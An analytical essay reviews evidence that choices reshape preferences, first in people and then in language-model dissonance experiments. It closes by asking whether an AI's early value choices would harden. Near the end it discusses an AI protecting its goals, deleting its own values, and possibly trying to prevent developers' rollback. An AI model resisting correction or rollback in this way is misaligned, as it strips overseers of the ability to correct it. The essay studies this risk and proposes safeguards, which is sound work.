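Supermarket records cover years of real purchases, though researchers don't control what people buy. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* (Hornsby and Love, 2020) cites a study by Peter Riefer and colleagues of 283,000 British consumers. The more times shoppers had repeated a choice, the more likely they were to repeat it. Hornsby and Love take this as evidence that choices reinforce themselves.

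Stable tastes could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 1,000 people buy a certain coffee and that their tastes never change. Half are loyal and buy the same coffee again 90% of the time, while the other half like variety and buy it again 50% of the time.

| Purchases of this coffee in a row | Loyal shoppers left | Variety seekers left | Share who buy it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 70% |
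| 2 | 450 | 250 | 76% |
| 3 | 405 | 125 | 81% |

The repeat rate rises because the variety seekers drop out, leaving a group that was loyal from the start. Shoppers do differ in this way. In *New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017), Riefer says that people who explored a lot in one type of product tended to do so in the others, and that their rates of exploration were "remarkably stable" over many years, though with trends within that stability. The same sorting can also happen within one person's purchases. If a shopper loves one coffee and tolerates three others, most of her long runs of repeat purchases will be of the coffee she loves.

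People may also repeat a choice because of what they have learned. A shopper who buys a coffee for the fifth time knows that it suits her and has good reason not to risk a worse one. But she also knows less and less about how the rival brands now taste, which should eventually make her more curious about them. People can also repeat a choice out of habit, without having any opinion of it, as when someone reaches for the same jar every week without thinking about coffee.

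More recent findings on shopping have similar problems. Dolan (2026), in *How eating a product today shapes which brand you buy tomorrow*, reports that people who have recently consumed a product are more likely to buy it again, especially when budgets are tight or prices are high. Recent consumption might bring the product to mind, but people also consume what they already like. Shortages would be a better test. If a brand ran out for a month and many of its buyers kept buying the substitute after it returned, the change would be hard to explain by fixed tastes alone, though they might have learned that the substitute was better.

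### How early accidents could decide a taste

Hornsby and Love built a model of how repeated choices might create a preference where none existed. Each option is a set of attributes, such as a beer's taste and the color of its label. The simulated chooser has an ideal value for each attribute and a weight for how much attention it pays to that attribute, and it usually picks the option closest to its ideal values. After each choice, the model adjusts the ideal values and weights to make the same choice more likely next time.

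In one simulation, two types of beer tasted the same but had different labels, and the chooser's ideal began exactly halfway between them. The chooser's first choices were effectively random but happened to favor one type, which moved the ideal toward that label and made further choices of the same type more likely. The chooser also began to give more attention to labels, the only thing that distinguished the beers. After 10,000 choices, it strongly preferred the type it had first favored by chance.

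Choice alone hardens preferences in this simulation because Hornsby and Love wrote a rule that makes every choice more likely to recur. The simulation shows the consequences of that rule but does not test whether people follow it. The simulated chooser also never tastes the beer, so experience can't correct its preferences. In Wagner and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, people learned from rewards as well as from repetition.

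Hornsby and Love tested one prediction on people. Participants voted for one of two imaginary candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs, and later learned the candidate's position on an issue such as abortion or immigration. They were more likely to agree with a position if their chosen candidate held it, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. The effect of a trivial choice had apparently spread to much more important views. But shared tastes might explain the result, since cat lovers might trust a fellow cat lover's opinions without ever voting for them. Agreement just after a vote also doesn't show that participants would still hold the view a month later.

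### Voters who were just old enough

Sharot suggested to the Association for Psychological Science that repeatedly endorsing a political party might entrench a preference for it. Comparing voters with nonvoters would not show this, because people with strong opinions are more likely to vote. Washington and Mullainathan (2009), in *Sticking with Your Vote*, avoided this problem by using the voting age, since eligibility depends on people's birthdays rather than their opinions. A typical 20-year-old had been old enough to vote in the presidential election two years earlier, while a typical 19-year-old had been 17 and could not vote.

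Two years after the election, opinions of the president were two to three times as polarized among people who had been old enough to vote as among comparable people who had been too young. Many eligible young people do not vote, so if voting caused the whole difference, its effect on those who did vote must have been even larger.

In an earlier version of the paper, Mullainathan and Washington checked whether 20-year-olds are simply more opinionated than 19-year-olds. They found no difference in polarization in years when both groups, or neither, had been old enough to vote in the previous presidential election. They also found that opinions were more polarized about senators elected in presidential election years, when turnout is high, than about those elected in other years, though the published paper describes these effects as smaller.

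The age check does not separate the effect of voting from the effect of preparing to vote. People about to vote for the first time have more reason than 17-year-olds to follow the campaign, argue about it with friends and read the leaflets, and those activities could polarize opinions even if marking the ballot did nothing. Presidential campaigns also draw more attention to national politics, so turnout is not the only difference between presidential years and others.

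Results from later tests are mixed. *Correcting Mistakes* (Elinder, 2012) used the same age restriction but measured attitudes just before elections, when they best predict how people will vote. It found no effect of past voting on attitudes in either Sweden or the United States. Michael McGregor's 2013 study of Canada did find that voting shifted attitudes.

The difference in timing matters for hardening. If voting polarizes opinions midway through a president's term but the effect vanishes by the next election, it is gone when voters could act on it. The original result may also have been a fluke, or campaigns may polarize everyone so much before an election that a small difference between age groups disappears. Most voters probably start with a real preference for one side, so even a lasting effect would not show what happens after a choice between nearly equal options.

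### Prices that follow a random number

The wine experiment, in which people's bids rose with the last digits of their social security numbers, comes from a 2003 paper by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They called the pattern coherent arbitrariness. A random number influences the first price a person names, and her later prices are consistent with that first price. In another of their experiments, people named the payment they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a higher sum asked for more than those who had first considered a lower one, and both groups asked for more when the noise was longer.

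Later experiments found much weaker effects. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried the procedure and found that the random number had very little influence with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014. Their effect was smaller than the original and not statistically significant.

Memory alone could also explain why the later prices were consistent, since a person who has just bid $10 for one bottle can remember that bid and offer more for a better one. She gave all her prices in a single session, so they do not show whether she would still follow the same starting point a week later, after seeing what shops charge for wine.

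### People who change their minds

If choosing reliably made people want what they chose, they should rarely reverse a choice when given the chance. In *Menu Design Meets Market Design*, Caspari, Hild and colleagues (2026) gave people that chance in an experiment with real consequences. Participants made fifteen choices among bundles of tasks that required real effort, and their best strategy was to take the bundle they liked most. Some chose from a large menu and others through a series of choices between two bundles. Afterwards, the experimenters asked them without warning to reconsider each result against a bundle they had turned down.

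Participants reversed about one choice in six. Almost one choice in five was for a bundle that was objectively worse than another, so many of the first choices were probably mistakes. Breaking the decision into pairs did not help. It led participants with lower ability to reverse more of their choices and made them even more overconfident in those choices.

These people had no reason to expect a second chance, so on Festinger's account they should have begun justifying their choices. Whatever justifying they did, they still corrected one in six. But the reversal rate alone can't show whether choosing made people more loyal to their choices, because the experiment had no group that considered the same bundles without having chosen first. If one in four decisions in such a group had gone the other way, choosing would have made people noticeably more loyal, and if one in six had, it would have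 had no effect.

Caspari and colleagues also cite a decision with much higher stakes, in which New York City families rank the high schools they want for their children. About 7% reapply after learning which school they were assigned. More than 70% of those who reapply reverse their earlier ranking, asking for a school that they had ranked lower or left off the list a few months before.

That is about 5% of all families, and they are the most likely to have changed their minds, since satisfied families have no reason to reapply. Some may have visited the school, moved house or heard where their child's friends were going. What these families learned or felt in the following months outweighed any tendency to justify their original ranking.

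## Dissonance and commitment experiments on language models

The subjects of these experiments have been people and a few monkeys. Researchers have recently run some of the same procedures on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. For each piece, it uses all the text in the conversation so far to calculate how likely each possible continuation is, then picks one partly at random. The calculation depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which developers set during training and which normally stay fixed afterwards.

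Earlier text can therefore change a model's next answer without changing the model. Suppose a model answers that it would take the coffee-maker over the lamp and then rates both. That answer is now part of its input, so it may rate the coffee-maker higher. A new conversation doesn't include that answer, so the ratings should return to what they were.

### Essays about Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran an induced-compliance experiment on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favor of the Russian leader Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution as a control, each in a separate conversation. The researchers told it that it could freely choose which kind of Putin essay to write, but that they already had some of one kind and needed more of the other.

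They then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, using its general knowledge and ignoring the earlier task. Even so, its combined rating was much higher after a favorable essay than after a control essay (d = 2.16) and much lower after a critical one (d = 1.80).

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of them, the researchers offered the same choice. In the other half, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay, adding, for example, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." They preregistered both studies, the first after collecting the data but before examining them. The table gives the average ratings in the second study, in standard deviations from the overall average.

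| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 (d = 3.23) | 2.32 (d = 4.18) |

Offering a choice widened the gap by about a third. Compared with the control essays, it added 0.29 to the shift after favorable essays and 0.27 to the opposite shift after critical ones.

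These values of d are far larger than those in human experiments, but the two are not comparable, because the standard deviation in a human experiment includes real disagreements between people. Lehr and colleagues questioned one model repeatedly, and it gave similar answers each time. In one of their pilot studies, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 5.2 on average after it was required to write a favorable essay and 2.9 after a critical one. The standard deviation was about half a point, so d was 4.4. Among people whose ratings had a standard deviation of two points, the same gap would give a d of about 1.2.

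The effect of choice was less consistent in the pilots, and in this pilot it appeared only after critical essays. Lehr and colleagues ran twelve pilots and report that most supported the effect, but a few did so less clearly. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* says they also found the main result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

GPT-4o might have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, which could explain the extra gap. To check, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for clarity, positivity and two other qualities. Controlling for those ratings reduced the extra gap only from 0.56 to 0.53.

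Lehr and colleagues treat the effect of choice as the most humanlike part of their results, and describe attitude change without choice as unusual in people. But in the replication in 39 laboratories, students' attitudes changed about equally whether or not anyone had reminded them that they could refuse. GPT-4o's shift under orders is similar to the change in those students. Its extra shift after an offer of choice matches the textbook account of human behavior, but the largest test on humans did not support that account.

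GPT-4o could have learned that account from its training text, which probably included many descriptions of dissonance experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) shows that a model's knowledge of a famous experiment can strongly affect its answers. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had to judge the lengths of lines after several others had given the same wrong answer. It never followed them when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Lehr and colleagues did not name their experiment, but they took the wording of the choice from standard dissonance studies. Bose did not test whether a model responds to a familiar procedure without being told its name.

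### Does the effect of choice require a self?

Lehr and colleagues recognize that an essay praising Putin could make later text about him more favorable simply by being in the conversation, but they argue that this effect should be equally strong with or without a choice. They conclude from the difference between the choice and no-choice conditions that GPT-4o has developed a functional analog of a human self, though they do not claim that it is conscious.

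Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything in a conversation influences a model's output, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first study three times, and in some conversations supplied the essay themselves instead of having GPT-4o write it. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved toward the essay in both cases, whether they used the chat interface, used the API, or put the whole exchange into a single message.

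This is good evidence that the basic shift doesn't depend on the model having written the essay. But Lehr and colleagues had already accepted that the surrounding text might explain that shift, and Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between choice and orders. They answer that part of the evidence with the general point that small and seemingly arbitrary changes in a prompt can greatly alter what a model writes.

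The objection is plausible here because the two prompts differed in more than choice. In one, the researchers politely explained what they needed and left both positions open. In the other, they told GPT-4o that it "must" write a particular essay and then insisted on it. Holding 150 conversations in each condition measures the effect of those wordings precisely, but doesn't show that other ways of offering or withholding a choice would have the same effect. To show that, researchers would need to test many wordings of each.

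A choice could also matter because it normally reveals a preference, which the selection artifact also depends on. Someone who volunteers to praise a politician probably likes him, but someone ordered to may not. A model trained to continue text plausibly should therefore rate the politician higher after a voluntary essay than after a compulsory one. This explanation is close to Bem's self-perception theory, but it doesn't require the model to have a self or to change its attitude. Researchers could test it by asking a different model to predict the writer's ratings from the conversations. If its predictions differed between the two conditions as much as GPT-4o's ratings did, this kind of inference would be enough to explain the result.

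Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say in the abstract of *Reply to Cummins et al.* that they have new data that "invalidate" their critics' evidence, but the abstract does not describe the data. They also reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person, since they had written that it mimics dissonance and that their results do not show sentience. To support their original conclusion, new data would have to show that the effect of choice is stronger when the model wrote the essay itself, and that it persists when the wording changes.

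### Brehm's experiment with simulated shoppers

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) come closest to running a free-choice experiment on a language model. They had Google's Gemma 2 play characters who rated three products on Brehm's eight-point scale, chose one of two to take home, and rated all three again. A choice was hard if the character had first rated the two products within a point of each other, and easy if the ratings were at least three points apart.

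Some characters used the plain model. For others, the researchers turned a psychological theory into a series of questions that the model answered before each action. The version based on Festinger's theory identified conflicts among the character's attitudes, beliefs and behavior, generated three ways to resolve any important conflict, and added the most plausible one to the character's memory. Another version used Elliot Aronson's theory, which limits dissonance to threats to a person's view of herself as moral or competent. The table shows the average rise in the chosen product's rating across 50 simulations per condition.

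| Character | Hard choice | Easy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Festinger's dissonance theory | 1.18 | 0.15 |
| Aronson's self-consistency theory | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| Bem's self-perception theory | 1.45 | −0.50 |

The theory-based characters show that a model can act out a theory when instructed to, not that it has the tendency the theory describes. Matyas and colleagues adjusted these characters and their surroundings until the known effects appeared. They also told the Festinger version that people usually rationalize what they have done instead of reversing it.

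The plain model's result is more informative but imprecise. The rise of 0.20 after hard choices has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.47, which includes both zero and the rises of 0.26 and 0.38 that Brehm found after difficult choices. (Matyas and colleagues give Brehm's figure as 0.86, which is close to his average for the total spreading of both products.) Hard choices also came with an extra sentence describing the character's dilemma, so difficulty was not the only difference between the conditions.

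The experiment used only the choose-between order, so even a clear rise in the plain model could have come from selection alone. Selection probably explains little of the much larger rises in the theory-based characters, unless the added questions made their ratings much noisier than the plain model's.

Matyas and colleagues also simulated the experiment in which Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to call a boring task interesting. They report that the plain model showed no attitude change there either. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) similarly reports that its simulated participants acknowledged the dissonance but did nothing to reduce it, and that the size of the payment made no difference.

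### Keeping an answer that is still visible

A separate experiment tested whether models stick to an answer because they can see that they gave it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then passed on advice, supposedly from another model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank, and asked for a final answer. In half of the conditions, the model could still see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

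The main results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. The table shows how often it changed its answer in the main experiment and two variations.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Real cities, only when the advice disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with all latitudes given in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
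| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When the advice was blank, Gemma changed roughly one answer in eight (judging from the reported averages) if its first answer was hidden, and none if it was visible. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised the probability it assigned to that answer by about 0.21.

This design controls well for selection. The first answer reveals which option the model was leaning toward whether or not it stays visible, so that lean should make the model repeat its answer equally often in both conditions. The hidden condition also measures how often the model changes its answer through randomness alone.

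Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models have a drive to be consistent with their own earlier answers, because the effect disappeared when they attributed the answer to another model. Cummins and colleagues found that authorship made no difference, but they used 600-word essays, whose arguments and praise can influence a later rating whoever wrote them. The answers in Kumaran and colleagues' study were single letters, which show almost nothing except which option the author chose, so the author matters more.

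The result does not require a drive, though. In most written conversations, a speaker who has just given an answer repeats it, and a model could have learned that pattern. Kumaran and colleagues tested for simple copying with a task the model could do perfectly, finding the even number in a pair. When they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, the model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. When they left the correct answer in place, the model changed it 8.8% of the time. So the model was not copying blindly, but it might still rely on a visible answer when it is unsure, as it would be in a near-tie.

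That test also resembles a choice-blindness experiment, since the researchers told the model it had given an answer that it had not. The model kept the false answer about a quarter of the time, although the advice supported the wrong number in some of those trials.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, o1-preview and a small DeepSeek model. They report the same bias in the Gemma 3 models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The DeepSeek model did not follow the advice, which limited what they could analyze. All the questions had correct answers, so these experiments measure commitment to a factual judgment rather than a change in preference.

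Evidence on other kinds of commitment is mixed. Bose found no sign in gpt-oss-120B of the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with a project because of what they have already spent on it.

### What a sound free-choice experiment would need

Nobody appears to have published a free-choice experiment on a language model that controls for the selection artifact. Nobody seems to have repeated Lehr and colleagues' comparison between giving a model a choice and giving it orders on the newer models of 2026, either. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) tested what they call dissonance in four models by presenting evidence against the models' stated views on health. This tests persuasion, because the models had no choice or essay of their own to justify.

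The artifact would affect models too, because their answers are partly random. Suppose a model's ratings of two mugs average 6.8 and 7.2 over many conversations. In one conversation it rates both 7, then has an 80% chance of choosing the second mug. New ratings will average 0.4 higher for the second mug, so the expected spreading is (0.8 × 0.4) − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.24, even though the choice had no effect.

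Researchers could measure this artifact more cleanly in a model than in a person. They could collect the first ratings, the choice and the second ratings in three separate conversations. The model's parameters would be fixed and it would have no record of the choice, so any spreading would be artifact or noise. If they then repeated the second ratings with the choice included in the conversation, any additional spreading would be an effect of seeing the choice. Unlike the choose-last control, this would not require two equally noisy sets of choices.

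Researchers could also assign the choice by editing the conversation so that a coin toss decides which mug the model appears to have taken. Human choice-blindness experiments need a card trick to do this, and participants often notice. A model's only record of its choice is the text, though it might still detect that the edited answer is out of character.

Even then, closer thought about the options or memory of the choice could also explain a positive result, as *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) notes of human experiments. In one extra condition, the model could compare the mugs in writing without choosing. In another, it could see the same choice attributed to someone else. Using invented products and many different wordings would reduce the chance that the model was repeating what it had read about Brehm.

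Like all of the studies here, that experiment would still measure only the effect of text within a conversation. To test whether a choice can change a model in a way that outlasts the conversation, researchers could train one copy of a model on a set of arbitrary choices the model had made and another copy on the opposite choices, then compare what the two copies prefer in new conversations.

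## What the human evidence implies for an AI that settles its own value conflicts

An AI that revises its own goals would probably keep some trace of its choices. It might save notes for later conversations, train on its own outputs or eventually edit its own parameters. One choice could then influence many later ones, so it matters whether early choices would harden.

The argument that an AI's early value choices would harden can be illustrated with an assistant that values candor and kindness about equally. A novelist asks for its opinion of a weak manuscript, and because she happens to phrase the request bluntly, the assistant answers bluntly.

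1. The AI has values that conflict, and in some conflicts neither value is clearly stronger.
2. It settles some of these conflicts early and partly by accident, as when the novelist's phrasing tips the balance.
3. Each settlement shifts its values toward the option it picked, so the assistant now cares slightly more about candor.
4. The shift persists and influences how it settles later conflicts.
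5. Its final values therefore depend on early accidents. If the first novelist had sounded nervous, the assistant might have ended up putting kindness first.

### Why early accidents might matter

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that small differences in a self-modifying AI's early thoughts could determine which of its preferences win. Their evidence is anecdotal and comes from several adults they know, who trace their personal philosophy to a particular thought on a particular day in early childhood and doubt that they would have had the same thought later. Such memories are weak evidence, since people in choice-blindness experiments confidently explained choices they had never made.

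Yudkowsky and Soares also describe something close to step 3. In their example, someone drives to a store only to buy groceries, but after a hundred trips she has grown attached to the drive itself. In standard decision theory this should not happen. Learning that the store has run out of orange juice makes the trip less useful to her, but doesn't change how much she likes juice. People don't separate means from ends so neatly, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to be messy in their own ways.

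Richard Ngo proposes a more specific process in *Value systematization* (2023), in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it increases welfare, and lie when lying increases it more. Ngo suggests that training could distill an AI's thoughts about a new tradeoff into its parameters. The assistant's reasoning about the novelist would then become part of what it values, which would cover steps 3 and 4. Ngo accepts that the theory is very speculative. A commenter on his post suggests a simpler route, in which a mind settles a clash between two rules by gut feeling and then adds the result to the rules as an exception.

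Accidents could also matter without step 3. Philosophers use the term reflective equilibrium for a state in which a person's general principles fit her judgments about particular cases, after she has adjusted each to match the other. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated this process with agents that accepted or rejected seven sentences linked by random logical arguments. The agents alternately revised their theory and their commitments to achieve the highest score on this formula:

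score = 0.55 × fit between theory and commitments + 0.35 × simplicity and scope of the theory + 0.10 × closeness to the initial commitments

When two revisions scored equally well, the program chose between them at random, and Freivogel followed every branch. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. From the other 23%, an agent could reach different conclusions depending on the program's random choices.

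Nothing in this model makes agents favor a revision because they chose it. An accident matters only because the agent builds on the result. Evidence against choice-induced preference change would therefore not rule out step 5. Starting views mattered more than ties. Among 2,444 pairs of agents with different starting views and only one possible outcome each, only 648 (27%) agreed at the end. Freivogel expects ties to have more influence in realistic problems, which involve far more than seven sentences.

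In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), simulated agents consider cases one at a time, as a deployed AI would. When an agent's rule clashes with its intuition about a case, it can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the rule or apply the rule more or less strictly. Agents with the same starting rule and the same intuitions could still end up with different rules. They diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each clash gave them another chance to respond differently. They mostly agreed only when they shared nearly everything, including the order in which they considered the cases.

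### Why reflection might correct them

Other writers expect some AIs to correct their early mistakes. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) quotes an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about corrigible AIs, which help their overseers correct them. Such an AI might misunderstand what its overseer wants, but it knows that the overseer would like it to understand better, so its errors should shrink. Christiano expects a distortion to persist in an AI that simply acts on its own preferences. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* similarly argues that AIs designed to learn human values should converge on them if they start close enough.

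That is a reasonable account of how an AI might correct errors, but a near-tie between values may not involve an error. If the overseers also value candor and kindness equally, they may not object to either answer to the novelist. They would notice a problem only after the assistant began giving blunt answers they thought cruel. Dai adds that overseers can have distorted values too, and may not want to hear arguments against those values. A commenter on the post points out that people's opinions would also change in a society partly built by the AI. People and AI could then settle into any of several stable arrangements, each acceptable to the people living in it.

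In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith explains why there may be no right answer to return to. If a robot has "maximize paperclips" written in a readable slot, we can check whether greater knowledge has changed its goal. Human values are a jumble with no such slot, and different ways of reflecting on them can lead to different results. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods, that turns altruists into egoists. A reader would approve of egoism afterwards, but if she had never read the novel, she would still approve of altruism. Similarly, the assistant might sincerely endorse a preference for candor that it acquired by accident.

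Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* that an AI will fix only what it already regards as a flaw. It will want to improve its predictions, because poor ones get in the way of almost any goal. But if it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall, it will see nothing wrong with that desire, because the desire leads to the enormous cheesecakes it wants.

Another commenter on Ngo's post argues that an agent that cares about several things has no reason to replace them with something simpler. He says it could use the simpler value as a shortcut and regularly check the results against what it really cares about. Ngo replies that the original values often don't determine what to do when they conflict. Both points can hold here. Caring equally about candor and kindness may not settle what to tell one novelist, but it is a reason against always ignoring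 kindness.

### How the steps compare with the human evidence

Step 3 has the best support. Choosing seems to shift preferences slightly, enough to matter in a near-tie. The effect did not appear in Alós-Ferrer and Granic's lottery experiment, but its first choices were not near-ties. Most of the other evidence concerns snacks, holidays and faces. People may hold values more firmly than tastes, or may have thought about them less.

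Step 4 has much weaker support. The few experiments that followed people for weeks or years have either conflicting results or serious flaws. In some studies, preferences changed only when people remembered their choice. People also reverse choices fairly often when asked to reconsider.

People settle small conflicts all their lives and still change their minds, so these findings give us no particular reason to expect an AI's early choices to become fixed. But people may change their minds because they forget, get bored and have new experiences, and an AI with permanent records might do none of these things. That difference is real, but the human evidence doesn't show lasting hardening, so we would need separate evidence about how a particular AI stores its choices to support this worry.

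### A toy model of hardening

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why persistence matters so much. Suppose the assistant repeatedly faces the same conflict between A (candor) and B (kindness). The gap is how strongly it favors A.

chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

When the gap is zero, the chance of picking A is 50%. Each pick of A raises the gap by 0.2, and each pick of B lowers it by 0.2. The table shows the chance of picking A again after a run of A picks, depending on how much of the gap fades before each new pick is added.

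| Picks of A in a row | Nothing fades | One tenth fades | Half fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 59% | 57% |
| 5 | 73% | 69% | 60% |
| 10 | 88% | 79% | 60% |
| Limit | 100% | 88% | 60% |

With fading, the gap can never exceed the shift divided by the share that fades. If half fades, the limit is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of picking A never rises above 60%, however long the run.

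Long runs are rare at the start. From a tie, the chance that the first ten picks will all be A is only about 2%. But if the effects of past picks don't fade, the assistant will eventually settle on one option for good, even after a mixed start. If its first pick is A, the chance that it will settle on A is 67%. Once it has picked A three more times than B, the chance is 91%.

Smaller shifts do not prevent this. If each pick moves the gap by 0.05 instead of 0.2, the first pick matters less and A has a 59% chance of winning. The assistant takes longer to settle, and the winner still depends on chance, but across more picks.

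Fading can keep an early lead from growing, so how long a shift lasts matters more than its size. Near a tie, a small gap in favor of A makes A slightly more likely to be chosen, which adds about 0.1 × gap to the gap on average. If more than a tenth of the gap fades each time, an early lead tends to shrink. If half fades, each shift would have to exceed 1.0, five times its original size, before a lead tended to grow.

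Accidents have limited influence even when nothing fades. If B starts ahead by 1, the assistant picks A 27% of the time at first, but A becomes the permanent winner only about 1% of the time. This kind of hardening mostly exaggerates preferences the AI already had, and accidents decide the outcome only when the options start close together.

The model leaves out learning from results, such as the novelist's reaction to the blunt answer. It also doesn't establish which column applies. The rule that Zylberberg and colleagues fitted to snack choices works like the column in which nothing fades. Their alternative explanation, a craving that wears off, is closer to the other two.

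### Records, training and consistency

In people, self-perception could produce a shift like the one in step 3. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe a shopper who infers that she likes a shampoo from having bought it before, forgetting that she was in a rush that day. An AI could make the same mistake with its own records. If the assistant writes only "I put candor first" in its note, it may later read this as evidence of a principle.

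An AI could avoid the shopper's mistake more easily than she can by recording, along with each decision, the deciding reason and how close the decision was. But the recorded reason would have to be accurate. A language model can write a convincing reason for almost any answer, and an invented argument for candor might influence later decisions more than a record of the outcome alone.

Memory also works differently in an AI. The same blunt answer could influence it for an hour or permanently, depending on where the system stores the answer. If the influence comes entirely from a stored note, deleting the note ends it. Training on the answer changes the AI's parameters, and that change remains even if the text is later deleted. The influence of text in the current conversation is more temporary.

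The evidence that discomfort drives preference change in people is weak, but an AI could favor consistency without feeling anything, for example because developers rewarded consistent answers. Ngo expects that developers might deliberately make an AI's values resistant to change, because a system whose values often shifted would be unreliable. Some language models already tend to stick to a factual answer when they can see that they gave it. But the effect of favoring consistency depends on what the AI tries to be consistent with. Matching its last answer would lead it to favor candor, while following a principle of weighing both values would bring it back toward balance.

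### Self-modification and goal protection

People can't simply delete a desire, but an advanced AI might be able to. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that starts out curious but has no attachment to its curiosity. It might replace the impulse with a calculation of how useful each piece of information would be. The commenter on Ngo's post who defended the original values also suggests that an agent might delete a value that its other values always outweigh, since computing it wastes computation.

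Deleting kindness would make the assistant's strong tendency toward candor permanent. If the assistant already chose candor in nearly every conflict, the deletion would change very few answers at the time, but it would leave the assistant with nothing to weigh against candor if circumstances changed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to drug addiction, in which someone takes a first step by mistake and is later unwilling or unable to turn back.

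An AI might also protect whatever goals it has, as Steve Omohundro argued in 2008. An AI that wants something can expect to get less of it if it is changed to want something else, so it has a reason to prevent the change. An assistant that had come to favor candor could resist attempts to restore the balance, even if it knew the preference had arisen by accident. This differs from dissonance reduction because the assistant would only need to act on its current values, without having to justify its choice or like candor more than before.

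Goal protection can also work against hardening. While the assistant still values candor and kindness equally, it has a reason to prevent a lasting shift toward either, because it would then neglect the other. Goal protection would preserve an accidental shift only if the protection began after the shift, or if the shift was too gradual for the assistant to notice. Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI may avoid building a more capable system because it can't be sure the new system would share its goals. The same caution should make an AI reluctant to edit its own values carelessly.

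### Keeping early decisions reversible

Developers can save a copy of an AI before it starts settling value conflicts and restore that copy later. This rollback would undo changes from both training and notes. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the AI would lose anything useful it had learned since the copy was saved. An AI that protects its goals might also try to prevent the rollback.

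Developers could also use a saved copy to check whether a decision was an accident. They could present the novelist's request to a hundred fresh copies, with small changes in wording. If 52 put candor first, the original decision was close to a coin toss. If 95 did, it probably reflected something stable in the AI's values. Researchers can't run this test on a person, because a person can face a choice for the first time only once.

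A simpler method is to have the AI decide again without seeing its first answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their experiment. This removes the influence of the record, but if training on the first answer has already shifted the AI's values, the second decision will reflect that shift. Developers would therefore need to use a copy from before that training. A different second answer also wouldn't necessarily be better, since when the options are nearly tied, it might be due to chance as well.

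The AI could also mark close decisions as provisional, so that it doesn't treat them as precedents and developers don't train on them. To do this, it would need to measure how close each decision was. Kumaran and colleagues calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each answer, without showing the model the result. They first had to adjust those probabilities to match how often the model was right. Questions about values have no answer key, so developers would have to compare the probabilities with something else, such as how often fresh copies of the model disagree.

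Leaving conflicts open has a drawback. Baumgaertner and Lassiter note that agents who can put off hard cases indefinitely may never reach a settled view. The assistant can answer one novelist without permanently ranking candor against kindness, but if it treats every close case as new, two writers with equally weak manuscripts may get very different replies. In this case it could avoid much of the problem by asking each writer how blunt to be.
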